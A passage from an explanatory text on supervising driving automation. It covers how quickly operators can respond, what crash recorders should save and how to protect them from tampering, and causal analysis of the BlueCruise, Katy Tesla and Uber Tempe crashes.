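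The NTSB concluded that both drivers failed to respond because of distraction and over-reliance, and in Philadelphia also because of alcohol. It also listed the car's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing factor in San Antonio, and Ford's failure to make BlueCruise work properly with its speed-limiting function as one in Philadelphia. Drivers could leave that function off, or set it to cruise at up to 20 mph over the limit.

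It recommended that Ford's monitoring account for short glances away that add up over time, tell whether a driver is looking at the road or a phone, and give alerts early enough to limit how long drivers look away. It also wanted emergency braking to stay on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and the system to allow only smaller margins above the speed limit. It asked the federal regulator, NHTSA, to require effective driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation, and to require those cars to record data about it. It also recommended that the Department of Transportation issue guidelines that include maximum speeds based on what a system can handle.

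Ford replied that it would seriously consider the recommendations and that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", Skores reports in *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. Ford also pointed out that alcohol had impaired one of the drivers, according to Shepardson, and that drivers are always responsible for adjusting their speed, according to ArcaMax. Even if all of this is true, it doesn't answer the NTSB's complaint, which was about the design. The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations, but NHTSA can order changes, and Shepardson reports that it has three investigations of BlueCruise pending.

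### How much time the operator has

Whether an operator can prevent a crash depends first on how much time they have, which is usually less than it seems. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph) and its driver can first see a stopped vehicle 120 m ahead. The car will reach it in 120/30 = 4 seconds. But braking at 6 m/s² takes 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 m, so the driver must start braking within the first 45 m. That leaves 1.5 seconds to notice the vehicle, realise that the program will not stop the car, and press the pedal.

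A simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, which the NTSB cites, gives an idea of how little time the driver has. Hazards appeared just after drivers looked back at the road. On average, drivers took 1.5 seconds to respond after looking away for less than 1.1 seconds, and 2 seconds after looking away for more than 1.6 seconds. The table applies these times to the example. In the last row, the stopped vehicle comes into view just as the driver starts a 1.6-second glance away from the road.

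| Situation | Time before braking | Distance left to brake | Speed at impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short glance has just ended | 1.5 s | 75 m | Stops in time |
| Long glance has just ended | 2.0 s | 60 m | 13.4 m/s |
| Long glance is just starting | 3.6 s | 12 m | 27.5 m/s |

The people in that study were driving by hand, so they did not also have to work out whether a program was about to brake. Drivers who are supervising a program may well take longer.

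With the same braking, the San Antonio driver had about 9 seconds to start braking. The Philadelphia driver had about 2.4 seconds at 71 mph and would have had 6.3 at the speed limit, though she may have had less because another car swerved out of her lane shortly before the crash. The two cases call for different remedies because better monitoring might have saved the Honda driver in San Antonio, but speeding had already removed most of the time the Philadelphia driver had to start braking.

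### Testing a supervision arrangement

An organisation that relies on operators as a safeguard can test whether that safeguard works. To find out what operators know, a tester interrupts them at unpredictable moments in a simulator, hides the displays, and asks which mode the program is in, what it has detected and what it will do next. The tester then checks their answers against the program's trace. Many of the interruptions should come just after a mode change, so that operators can't score well by always naming the most common mode.

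The tester also inserts failures, including some that set off no alarm, and measures how many operators notice and how long they take to act effectively. The clock should start at the first visible sign of trouble and stop when the operator brakes or steers, not when they look up. The tester then compares each response time with the time available for that hazard, because averages can mislead. If response times are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 1.4 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.4, about 40% of drivers will miss a limit of 1.5 seconds even though the average driver meets it. To find out whether supervising has made people slower, the tester compares them with a second group that does the same task by hand.

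Knowing why operators miss things also helps in choosing a remedy. Mumaw (2000) describes a study that tried to separate poor scanning from poor knowledge of the system. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots flew an hour-long simulated flight with planted events while researchers recorded where they looked. Afterwards, the pilots took a test of their understanding of the system. A pilot who never looks at the mode display may need an alert, whereas one who looks and draws the wrong conclusion needs a clearer display or better training.

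Only the first inserted failure fairly tests how an operator responds to a surprise, because operators who have met one will expect another. Each operator therefore provides about one useful result. If 60 operators all respond in time, the true rate of late or missed responses could still be as high as 5% under the 3/n bound.

Even then the result will probably be too favourable, because people find rare events harder to spot. The NTSB cites a laboratory experiment in which only 1% of brief road scenes contained a hazard, and participants missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. Real failures can be far rarer, and no test can run for years to match them. Airport security partly solves this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and measures their performance at work, but nobody can safely do the equivalent with a moving car on a public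 road.

### Better displays, or a different job for the operator

Sarter and Woods thought that design and training could remove much of the difficulty. They wanted displays that clearly show the current mode and coming changes, and training that explains how the whole system works instead of giving recipes for particular tasks. Their results support this, since the pilots lacked facts that training or a display could have given them. The NTSB's recommendations take a similar approach to attention.

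Others think that people cannot reliably supervise a program that rarely fails, however good the display. The best evidence about cars comes from *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), by Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, in which 76 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag. Twenty-one drivers crashed into the object while looking straight at it, so even a perfect gaze monitor would not have helped them. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road, and some had received explicit instructions about the system's limits.

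On this view, making the program more reliable can lead to more uncaught failures. If it fails once every 10,000 miles and drivers catch 99% of its failures, one goes uncaught every million miles. If engineers make it ten times more reliable, but drivers relax and catch only 80%, one goes uncaught every 500,000 miles.

The two sides are partly talking about different failures. Better information should help an operator who is watching but misunderstands the software, and is much less likely to help one who has stopped watching because it has never been needed. Paying people to watch does not solve this either. Uber's safety operator was looking at a phone before a fatal crash in 2018. Aviation is the optimists' strongest evidence, but airliners have two trained pilots, who often have much longer than 1.5 seconds to respond.

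How much time the operator has to respond therefore seems a better guide than whether people can supervise in general. If a program can stop and wait for an answer, the operator does not have to stay vigilant, although the answer may still be wrong, as a Waymo remote assistant's was. If it cannot wait, its makers should not rely on the operator unless a realistic test has shown that operators respond in time. They can instead restrict the program to conditions it can handle alone. Limiting BlueCruise to 65 mph, for example, would have kept the cruise control's response to stationary vehicles switched on, although the sensors would still have had to recognise the vehicles.

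Ford plans to launch a system in 2028 that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, according to ArcaMax. Drivers won't have to supervise such a system constantly, but it may still have to hand control back to them. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 30 m/s, a car would have to drive itself safely for another 770 m before the slowest driver took over.

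## Recording enough to reconstruct a decision

When a driver and a program share control of a car, people may disagree after a crash about whether the driver or the program was in control. The driver may not remember, and the program may not have saved its earlier inputs. The makers therefore have to decide what to record before they know what will go wrong.

### What to save

The braking car shows how much a few missing numbers can matter. Suppose it is travelling at 15 m/s towards an obstacle, takes ten distance readings per second, and brakes after two consecutive readings below 26.25 m. Its trace might look like this:

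| Time (s) | Reading (m) | Short readings in a row | Command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 | 27.4 | 0 | None |
| 0.1 | 25.9 | 1 | None |
| 0.2 | 27.0 | 0 | None |
| 0.3 | 22.9 | 1 | None |
| 0.4 | 21.4 | 2 | Brake |

The true distance at 0.2 s was 24 m, so that reading was 3 m too long. It reset the count and delayed the brake command by 0.2 s, during which the car travelled 3 m. If the recorder had saved only two rows per second, an investigator would have seen no braking at 0.0 s and braking under way at 0.5 s. A bad reading, a slow computer or a lower threshold would each explain that.

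Each item in a trace answers a question that the others cannot.

| Item to save | Question that needs it |
| --- | --- |
| Inputs as the program received them | Did the sensor report 24 m or 27 m? |
| Internal state | Was this the first short reading or the second? Which mode was the program in? |
| Software version and settings | Was the threshold 26.25 m, or the corrected 27.75 m? |
| Options considered | Did the program reject braking, or never evaluate it? |
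| Action | Did the program command braking, and did the brakes respond? |
| Human commands | Did the driver press a pedal or switch the program off? |
| Synchronised times | Did the driver act before or after the program? |

A recording needs to include the program's internal state because recordings usually start partway through a trip. Anyone with all the readings can work out the count, but if this recording had started at 0.3 s, nobody could tell from the first reading alone whether the program should have braked on it. For a program that uses chance, the state also includes the random numbers it drew.

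With the corrected threshold, the same readings would have led to braking at 0.1 s. An investigator who reran them on the corrected version would wrongly conclude that the program had malfunctioned. The maker therefore has to keep a working copy of every version it has released, and the trace has to record which one was running.

Chernov (2026) proposes in *Brain API* that software which chooses how to carry out a request should save the rules it applied, the alternatives it rejected and the reasons. He tested a prototype on published rules about which programs may run on a computer cluster. He could answer all six of his audit questions from its records, but only two from an ordinary log, and he could reconstruct every decision from its record alone. He chose the questions himself. The test also covered only the application of fixed rules, so it doesn't show that a language model's choices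 could be reconstructed this way.

The records from the two BlueCruise crashes are easy to misread. When Ford's software detected no vehicle ahead, it recorded the vehicle type as "Moving" by default, so anyone who didn't know this could conclude that it had detected a moving car. In Philadelphia, the software requested a collision warning in the last fifth of a second, but the NTSB could not establish whether the driver received it, because the module saved requests but not whether they were carried out. More helpfully, the airbag module recorded separately whether emergency braking was switched on and whether anything had requested it, so investigators could tell that the driver had not disabled emergency braking and that the system had not detected a hazard.

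### What the record settled in Katy

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 reached the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, where traffic has to turn right. It went straight on and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, aged 76. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026).

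The NTSB published its preliminary findings on 15 July. According to its *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which requires the driver to watch the road. The car's data indicate that he then overrode the system by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed. *Tesla Lawsuit Filed Over Death of Martha Avila* reports that the data also show the accelerator at 100% six seconds before the crash and no braking.

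If the pedal reading is correct, the driver chose the speed. That is consistent with his account, because he could have turned the system on and then overridden it. Much of the confusion afterwards came from treating "on" and "in control" as the same thing. Tesla's head of AI said the system wasn't engaged at the time of the crash (Transport Topics, 2026), whereas the NTSB said the driver had engaged it and then overridden it.

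The difference matters because pressing the accelerator may override only part of the system. In the criminal complaint, quoted in Covering Katy's *Tesla Driver Charged With Manslaughter After Fatal Crash Into Katy Home*, an investigator states that a driver can use the pedal to go faster while staying in self-driving mode. The preliminary report does not state whether the program was still steering. By the end it could hardly have made the turn, because at 70 mph a corner with a radius of 10 m would require a sideways acceleration of about ten times gravity. But a fuller record could show whether the program had detected the end of the road, and whether it warned the driver while there was still time to brake.

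The record also cannot show why the driver pressed the pedal. According to the complaint, he remembered changing the music and looking at the navigation screen, and told medical staff that he had "passed out". Hospital tests found no evidence of a seizure, stroke or heart attack. Prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter, and the case was still pending in mid-July.

Avila's family has sued both the driver and Tesla, alleging among other things that the car may have accelerated without the driver's command. Tesla replies that the accelerator remained fully pressed even after the impact, according to Covering Katy's *Family Sues Tesla, and Driver Despite Early Evidence Pointing Away From Vehicle*. That is weak evidence against the allegation, because a sensor stuck at 100% would produce the same record as a foot on the pedal. The sheriff's office had found no evidence of a mechanical malfunction,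 and a stuck sensor seems much less likely than a pressed pedal. But the "100%" in the trace is the pedal's position as the car measured it, like the braking car's reading of 27 m. Accelerator pedals normally have two position sensors, so saving both raw readings would help to rule out a fault, though camera footage of the driver's feet would help more.

Condon says the findings suggest that the self-driving software was not to blame. That is reasonable as far as the speed is concerned, but the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

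### How much to keep, and for how long

Saving everything is practical only for some kinds of data. A recorder that saves ten 8-byte numbers ten times per second fills about 69 megabytes a day, while one uncompressed high-definition camera at 30 frames per second produces about 16 terabytes. Most makers therefore keep detailed data in a short loop that overwrites itself, and save the loop permanently only when an event such as an airbag deployment triggers it.

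The recording loop has to be long enough to include the decision as well as the crash. In Katy, a recorder that kept five seconds would have shown the accelerator already fully pressed, but not the moment the driver pressed it or what the program was doing just before. Ford's module kept only two seconds before the Philadelphia crash, with one 120-by-160-pixel image per second. The NTSB found that this limited what it could learn about how the car ahead had moved.

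Triggers also fail, as in San Antonio, where the same type of module saved nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost power, but police footage showed its hazard lights flashing afterwards, and investigators never found the reason. A trigger also misses any harm that does not involve a collision, such as a near miss that made another driver swerve.

The recorder should save the numbers that feed directly into a decision as often as the program uses them. For modes and settings, it only needs to save each change, as long as it also makes a regular entry to show that it is still working. Without those entries, nobody can tell whether a gap in the record means that nothing changed or that the recorder had stopped.

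How long to keep the data depends on how long it takes to discover harm. A car crash is usually obvious at once, although the maker may not hear of it for weeks. A hospital may discover a pattern of bad triage decisions only at its annual review. If it deletes logs after six months, about half of that year's decisions will already be impossible to reconstruct.

### Who holds the record, and whether anyone has changed it

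After a crash, often only the maker can read the data. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, point out that the relevant data may be stored in several devices, and that reading it may require special software and the maker's help. In the BlueCruise investigations, even Ford needed a tool from a supplier. The NTSB found that without Ford's support, neither it nor the police could have determined whether the cars were in BlueCruise mode.

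This arrangement lets a maker publish its account first. Tesla published its account of the Katy data four days after the crash, more than three weeks before the NTSB's report, according to Covering Katy. The NTSB's findings about the pedal agree with Tesla's account, which is good evidence that Tesla described that data correctly. But both accounts rely on the car's own electronics. Security camera footage of the car's path is a separate source that could confirm the speed but not the pedal's position.

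It is better to store the record in the vehicle, in a published format that investigators can read without the maker's help, and to send a copy elsewhere in case the crash destroys the original. If a program relies on an outside service, as hospital software may, the program's owner should save each reply as it arrives, because the service may not keep a copy.

Privacy is a good reason to limit who can read these records. A driving record can reveal where someone lives and worships, and Ford's system photographs the driver. European data protection law requires organisations to collect personal data only for stated purposes and gives people a right to have it erased in some circumstances. Singh and colleagues add that organisations sharing such data need to record when they shared it, with whom, and on what conditions.

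Investigators need to know that nobody has edited the log. Engineers can show this with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. Changing one digit of the file produces a very different string. If each entry includes the hash of the one before, anyone who alters an old entry must also recompute every later hash to hide the change.

Someone who controls the whole log could still change an entry and recalculate all the later hashes. To make such changes detectable, the system can regularly send its latest hash to an outside party, such as a regulator or an insurer. If it does so once an hour, up to an hour of entries before an accident may have no outside protection. Those entries matter most, so the system should also send a hash as soon as it detects a crash. The decision program itself should be able to add entries but not edit them, especially if it is a language-model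 agent that can write to files.

The same technique helps with the right to erasure. If the owner stores personal data separately and puts only its hashes in the chain, they can delete someone's data without breaking the chain. The chain doesn't show that an entry was true when it was recorded, because a distance reading that is 3 m too long still has a valid hash.

### Existing recorders and rules

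Most cars already have an event data recorder, usually in the airbag module. US rules don't require one, but if a car has one, it must save certain data, including speed and the use of the accelerator and brake. In 2024, NHTSA extended the required recording period before a crash from 5 seconds to 20 and raised the rate from two samples per second to ten. The longer period would cover the whole time the Katy driver is said to have held the pedal down. But the required data would not show whether self-driving was on, because no US federal rule requires partial driving automation to record crash data, as the NTSB found in its BlueCruise investigation.

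The NTSB has asked for such a rule since 2017. NHTSA planned to start work on one, but dropped it from its agenda in 2025. In letters of April 2026, the NTSB asked again, this time for records of at least whether the system was available, attempts to engage it, alerts to the driver, and faults. This would be a clear improvement, but the list omits what the sensors detected, which was one of the main gaps in the San Antonio record.

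UN Regulation 157, which many countries outside the United States apply, covers automated lane-keeping systems that let the driver stop watching the road under certain conditions. Cars with these systems must log each time the system turns on or off, asks the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre, and each time the driver overrides it. For each event, the log must include the reason, the date and time, and a way to identify the software version. A log like this would have settled the argument about whether Tesla's system was engaged, but the regulation does not cover supervised systems. The logged times need only be accurate to within a second, so an investigator who compares the log with another recorder of the same accuracy cannot be sure of the order of two events less than two seconds apart.

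In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that every robot and autonomous system should have the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously save sensor data and relevant internal status. They called it "ethical" because it would help establish who is responsible for an accident. It is the only one of these recorders designed for all kinds of robots, and it comes closest to recording the items listed above, but it remains a proposal.

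Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes if partial automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. These include any crash that kills someone or sets off an airbag, and manufacturers now have five days to report a crash after learning of it. The 30-second window avoids arguments about whether a driver had overridden the system just before impact.

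But a maker can report only the crashes it knows about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum. By the end of 2025, Ford had reported 35 incidents and Tesla had reported 2,439, about 85% of the total. Tesla's cars notify the company of most such crashes automatically, whereas Ford's data programmes were not designed to detect them. The totals therefore can't be used to judge whose system is safer. The NTSB wants automatic notification in all new cars with partial automation.

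The European Union's AI Act covers many programs outside transport. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require providers and users of these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 if someone has died. They must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

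A 2026 amending law, the Omnibus, postponed the duties on high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which include emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. Article 73 covers the same systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates. The logging articles do not apply directly to cars, which have their own EU rules. According to the NTSB, since July 2024 all new passenger cars in the EU have had to carry a recorder that also covers safety and accident-avoidance systems.

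| Recorder or rule | What it provides | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US event data recorder rule | Speed and pedal use before a crash | Whether automation was on |
| UN Regulation 157 | Who was in control, and why that changed | What the sensors detected |
| Ethical black box | Sensor data and internal status | No legal force |
| US crash-reporting order | Reports of certain crashes | Crashes the maker never hears about |
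| EU AI Act | Event logs and reports of serious incidents | No detailed list of contents for most systems |

### Testing the record before an accident

An auditor can find out whether a record is good enough by trying to rebuild past decisions from it. The auditor should choose the decisions at random, and add a few from awkward moments such as a mode change or a software update. Someone who did not build the program then works from the record and the archived software, without asking the maker for help. For each decision, that person should be able to do the following:

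1. Find the right entries from the time and place alone, and read them with publicly available tools.
2. Check the hashes and entry numbers, and find nothing altered or missing.
3. List every input the program received, with its units, and tell real values from default ones.
4. State which mode the program was in, and the values of any counters or other stored data that affected the decision.
5. Load the exact software version and settings, run them on the recorded inputs and state, and get the recorded decision.
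6. Name the options the program considered and the reason it rejected each of the others.
7. Separate what the program commanded, what a person commanded, and what the machine actually did.
8. Put the events in order, and say which ones are too close together for the clocks to separate.

A failure at step 5 may mean that the record is incomplete, but a program whose output varies from run to run can also fail this step if its recorder did not save the random numbers it used.

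The auditor should then try to break the recorder, for example by cutting the power during a simulated crash, filling the storage, or changing one entry in a copy of the log to see whether the check detects it. Deleting the last few entries is worth a separate test, because a chain of hashes with its end missing still looks intact unless an outside party holds a hash from the missing part.

If 60 randomly chosen decisions can all be rebuilt, the 3/n bound means that up to 5% of all decisions could still be impossible to rebuild. That share may be higher just before an accident, when damage and loss of power are much more likely, so the results of the simulated crashes deserve the most weight.

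## Reconstructing an accident and finding its causes

An investigator with a good record can establish what a program did. Finding out why it did so and why nothing else prevented the harm takes more work. The order of that work matters, because people who settle on an explanation early tend to notice only the evidence that fits it.

### The order of an investigation

1. Secure the evidence before anyone repairs or restarts the machine. Copy its recorders, and ask for phone records and camera footage before their owners delete them.
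2. Fix the software version. Get a working copy of the exact program, settings and maps, because the maker may update the rest of its fleet within days.
3. Build one timeline from all the sources, lining up their clocks on an event that every source recorded, usually the impact.
4. Locate the departure, the point where events left the course the designers intended. In the braking car, it could be in perception (the sensor reads 28 m instead of 25 m), prediction (the program expects the obstacle to move away), choice (the threshold is too short), execution (the brakes are weak) or supervision (the driver isn't watching). There may be several departures.
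5. Write down rival explanations, and note what evidence would count against each.
6. Test the explanations against the record and, where possible, by experiment.
7. Separate the last event before the harm from the factors that contributed to it.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On 18 March 2018, at 9:58 p.m., a Volvo test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting, but no crosswalk at that point. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the main account of the investigation.

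Uber gave the investigators the program's data for the whole trip, and video of the road and the operator. Volvo's own modules had recorded some of the same data, so the investigators could check the car's movements against a source that Uber had not built. They identified the software as version 2018.071.3pl, which the rest of Uber's Volvo fleet also used. A separate group at the agency covered the car's automation and wrote the *Vehicle Automation Report*.

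The table shows how the program classified Herzberg and where it expected her to go.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
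| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car slowed slightly towards the end, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The program never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. That was a failure of perception, but it need not have been fatal, because anything moving across the road towards the car's lane is a danger whatever its type. The more serious failure was in prediction. Each time the program changed its classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. From a single position, it could not work out which way she was moving. If the classification lasted long enough, the program assumed that she would do what vehicles and bicycles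 usually do, and travel along the lane. (The braking car had a similar weakness, since one long reading reset its count of short ones.)

Even with a correct classification, the program might not have predicted that the pedestrian would cross. It did not include crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's likely goals, so it could predict such a crossing only if it classified the person consistently and detected them moving that way.

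At 1.5 seconds before impact, the program planned to steer right around the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds, it calculated that this would no longer work and that it could not avoid a collision within its braking limits. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay, called action suppression, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During that second, the program was supposed to check the hazard or look for another path, and the operator could take over. But the program did not alert the operator when the delay began.

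After that second, the program still could not prevent the collision. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if doing so would only make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown.

The operator had been looking down towards the bottom of the centre console since about 6 seconds before the impact. She looked up about a second before it and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

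### Testing the rival explanations

The evidence suggests that the operator could have seen Herzberg in time, although she appears in the video from the car only about two seconds before the impact. Cameras are a poor guide to what a person can see at night, and investigators found that the road was much brighter than in the video. They also found that nothing blocked the operator's view. Four nights after the accident, police drove the same car towards an officer in similar dark clothing, who was holding a bicycle under the same lighting. The driver saw the officer from 637 feet. That probably overstates how far away the operator could have seen Herzberg, because the test driver was travelling at 5 mph and knew to look for someone.

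The operator said she had been using the tablet that displayed information from the driving program, but its log showed no interaction around that time. Records from a streaming company showed that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. Her phone was out of the camera's view, but the records and the direction of her gaze are strong evidence that she was watching the show on it. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down at the same place, once for 26.5 seconds without a break.

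An operator who was watching the road would probably have had enough time to stop the car. At 3.9 seconds before the impact, the car came out of a curve about 243 feet from the crash site, with Herzberg entering the lane to its left. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. It seems to have reached this figure by subtracting the 2.1 seconds needed to stop from the time before impact. This is cautious, because a braking car covers only about half the distance that it would at constant speed in the same time. At the measured braking rate of 0.92 g, the car needed roughly 70 feet to stop, which left 173 feet, or about 2.6 seconds, in which to start braking.

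The one-second delay is the most shocking detail in the record, but removing it alone might not have saved Herzberg. When it began, the car was about 22 m from her and travelling at 19.3 m/s. If it had immediately braked at the program's limit of 7 m/s², it would have hit her at

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 m/s, or about 17 mph

But Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could increase, to 5 m/s³, so the car would have needed more than a second to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s². With that limit, it would still have been travelling at roughly 30 mph when it hit Herzberg. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, raised the limit to 20 m/s³ and let the program brake hard even when it could not prevent the collision. The program lost more time to the prediction error than to the delay, because it had tracked her for 4.4 seconds before it detected the danger.

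The car also had Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with this system switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had designed the pedestrian function for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy, and its Volvo either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. The disabled Volvo braking is therefore one of the best-supported contributing factors.

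The investigators found no mechanical defects that could have affected the car, and the software reported no sensor failures. Every part of the system except the operator worked roughly as designed.

### From the car to the company and the regulators

The NTSB named the operator's failure, the last human failure before the crash, as the probable cause. It also listed several contributing factors.

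Uber did not have a separate safety division or a dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It rarely reviewed footage from the cameras facing the operators, and usually did so only after somebody had reported a problem. Operators were required to hold their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and regular reviews would have shown whether they did.

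Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test self-driving cars with a person inside. Guidance from NHTSA, the federal regulator, invited but did not require developers to submit safety reports, and NHTSA had no process for approving them. The NTSB named Arizona's weak oversight as a contributing factor in the accident. It did not name NHTSA as one, but it recommended that NHTSA make the reports compulsory and evaluate them.

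Herzberg's own actions were another contributing factor. She crossed in front of an approaching car, and tests found a high level of methamphetamine in her blood. The design of the road may also have mattered, because the central reservation had a decorative brick feature that looked like a footpath, though signs told people not to cross. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash. The NTSB describes this change but does not list the bricks as a contributing factor.

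### Causal Analysis based on System Theory

Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), Leveson's counterpart to STPA for use after accidents, is a method for working out how the factors in an accident affected one another, which a list of factors does not show. Analysts first establish the events and the hazard, then draw the control structure that was supposed to prevent that hazard. They ask what each controller did and why that seemed right at the time. They then look for weaknesses that affected several controllers, such as poor communication or gradual changes in the organisation, and finally recommend improvements.

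The table applies the third step to Tempe, using the NTSB's facts. The operator's reason is an inference, because nobody can know exactly why she trusted the car.

| Controller | What it did | What it was acting on | What it lacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving program | Did not plan to brake until 1.2 s before impact | Predictions that she would stay out of the car's lane | Her earlier positions |
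| Operator | Looked at her phone | Perhaps her 73 earlier trips on the route in self-driving mode | An early alert, and supervision |
| Uber's engineers | Switched off Volvo's braking | Radars that shared frequencies, and brakes that could not rank competing commands | An equally capable replacement |
| Uber's managers | Removed the second operator | A new tablet that simplified note-taking | Regular reviews of the videos |
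| Arizona | Allowed testing without an application | Existing traffic laws | Information about how Uber managed the risk |

The table shows that each safeguard depended on another. Uber's engineers let the program hold back from braking because the operator was there to take over, and the operator seems to have looked away because the program usually drove safely. Uber had already weakened several of the safeguards by switching off Volvo's braking, removing the second operator and seldom checking the videos.

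An investigation that looked for a single root cause could have stopped at the phone. The natural remedy would then have been to punish the operator and remind her colleagues of the rules. Uber had already tried this between April 2017 and February 2018, when it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The next month, an operator with a phone failed to see Herzberg. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* compares this approach to "whack a mole", because people fix symptoms while the process that produces them continues. According to the same slides, almost every accident involves some operator error, poor management decisions and flaws in the physical design, so finding one of these is no reason to stop looking.

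CAST also has weaknesses. It doesn't measure how much each factor mattered, and an analyst can nearly always find something that a manager or regulator might have done better. The NTSB's finding of "inadequate safety culture" could describe almost any company after a fatal accident, but it is useful here because the report ties it to specific facts, such as the lack of a safety manager and the rare video checks. An investigator should also test each factor by working out whether the outcome would probably have changed without it, as the Volvo simulation did for the factory braking.

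### Hindsight bias

Anyone who already knows that Herzberg died can easily read the timeline as a series of obvious warnings. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on how knowing an outcome affects people's judgement.

In the first experiment, students read a short description of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some also read a final sentence stating one of four possible outcomes as fact. The researcher assigned these outcomes at random, so most of these students received a false one. Everyone then used the description to estimate how likely each outcome had been.

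In one group, people who knew no outcome gave the British a 33.8% chance of winning, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57.2%. Across all the events, people rated the outcome they had been given as more likely in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reported outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. For example, people who thought the British had won attached more importance to a sentence about British officers learning caution after defeats.

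Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. They still rated that outcome 9.2 points more likely than people who did not know it. In the third experiment, students guessed the answers of others who did not know the outcome, and the difference was 8.7 points. So telling investigators to ignore what happened is unlikely to help much.

Fischhoff's exact figures may not be reliable. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the study. A 2021 replication of the second experiment, with 890 participants, succeeded, but the other two attempts, including one from 2025, failed. People can also be right to change their minds somewhat once they know an outcome, because the outcome is evidence about the situation that led to it. Still, the precautions take so little effort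 that they are worth taking even if the effect is smaller than Fischhoff found.

The most useful precaution is to judge each decision by what was known at the time. The investigator lists only the documents, test results and warnings that the decision-maker had, with their dates. In the Tempe case, Uber had good reason to expect people to cross away from crosswalks, because it trained its operators to look out for them, partly with moving dummies. It is therefore fair to criticise the company for software that did not treat this as normal pedestrian behaviour. The exact sequence of changing classifications would have been much harder to predict, so it is less fair to criticise the company for not foreseeing it.

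Uber's apparently good record, with no earlier death on the route, was also almost no evidence that its cars were safe. They had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about 0.006 deaths would be expected over that distance. Uber could have worked this out before the crash.

Another precaution is to ask people who do not know the outcome. An investigator could give ten engineers the design documents as they stood in February 2018, mixed with documents from projects that had no accidents, and ask them to list the most serious risks in each. If eight of them name pedestrians away from crosswalks, leaving out that risk was a poor decision by the standards of the time, but if only one does, most competent engineers would have made the same mistake. The design needs correcting either way, but the result should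 affect how harshly people judge its designers.

### Who takes the blame

Prosecutors charged only the operator over Herzberg's death. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a company. The following year, a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

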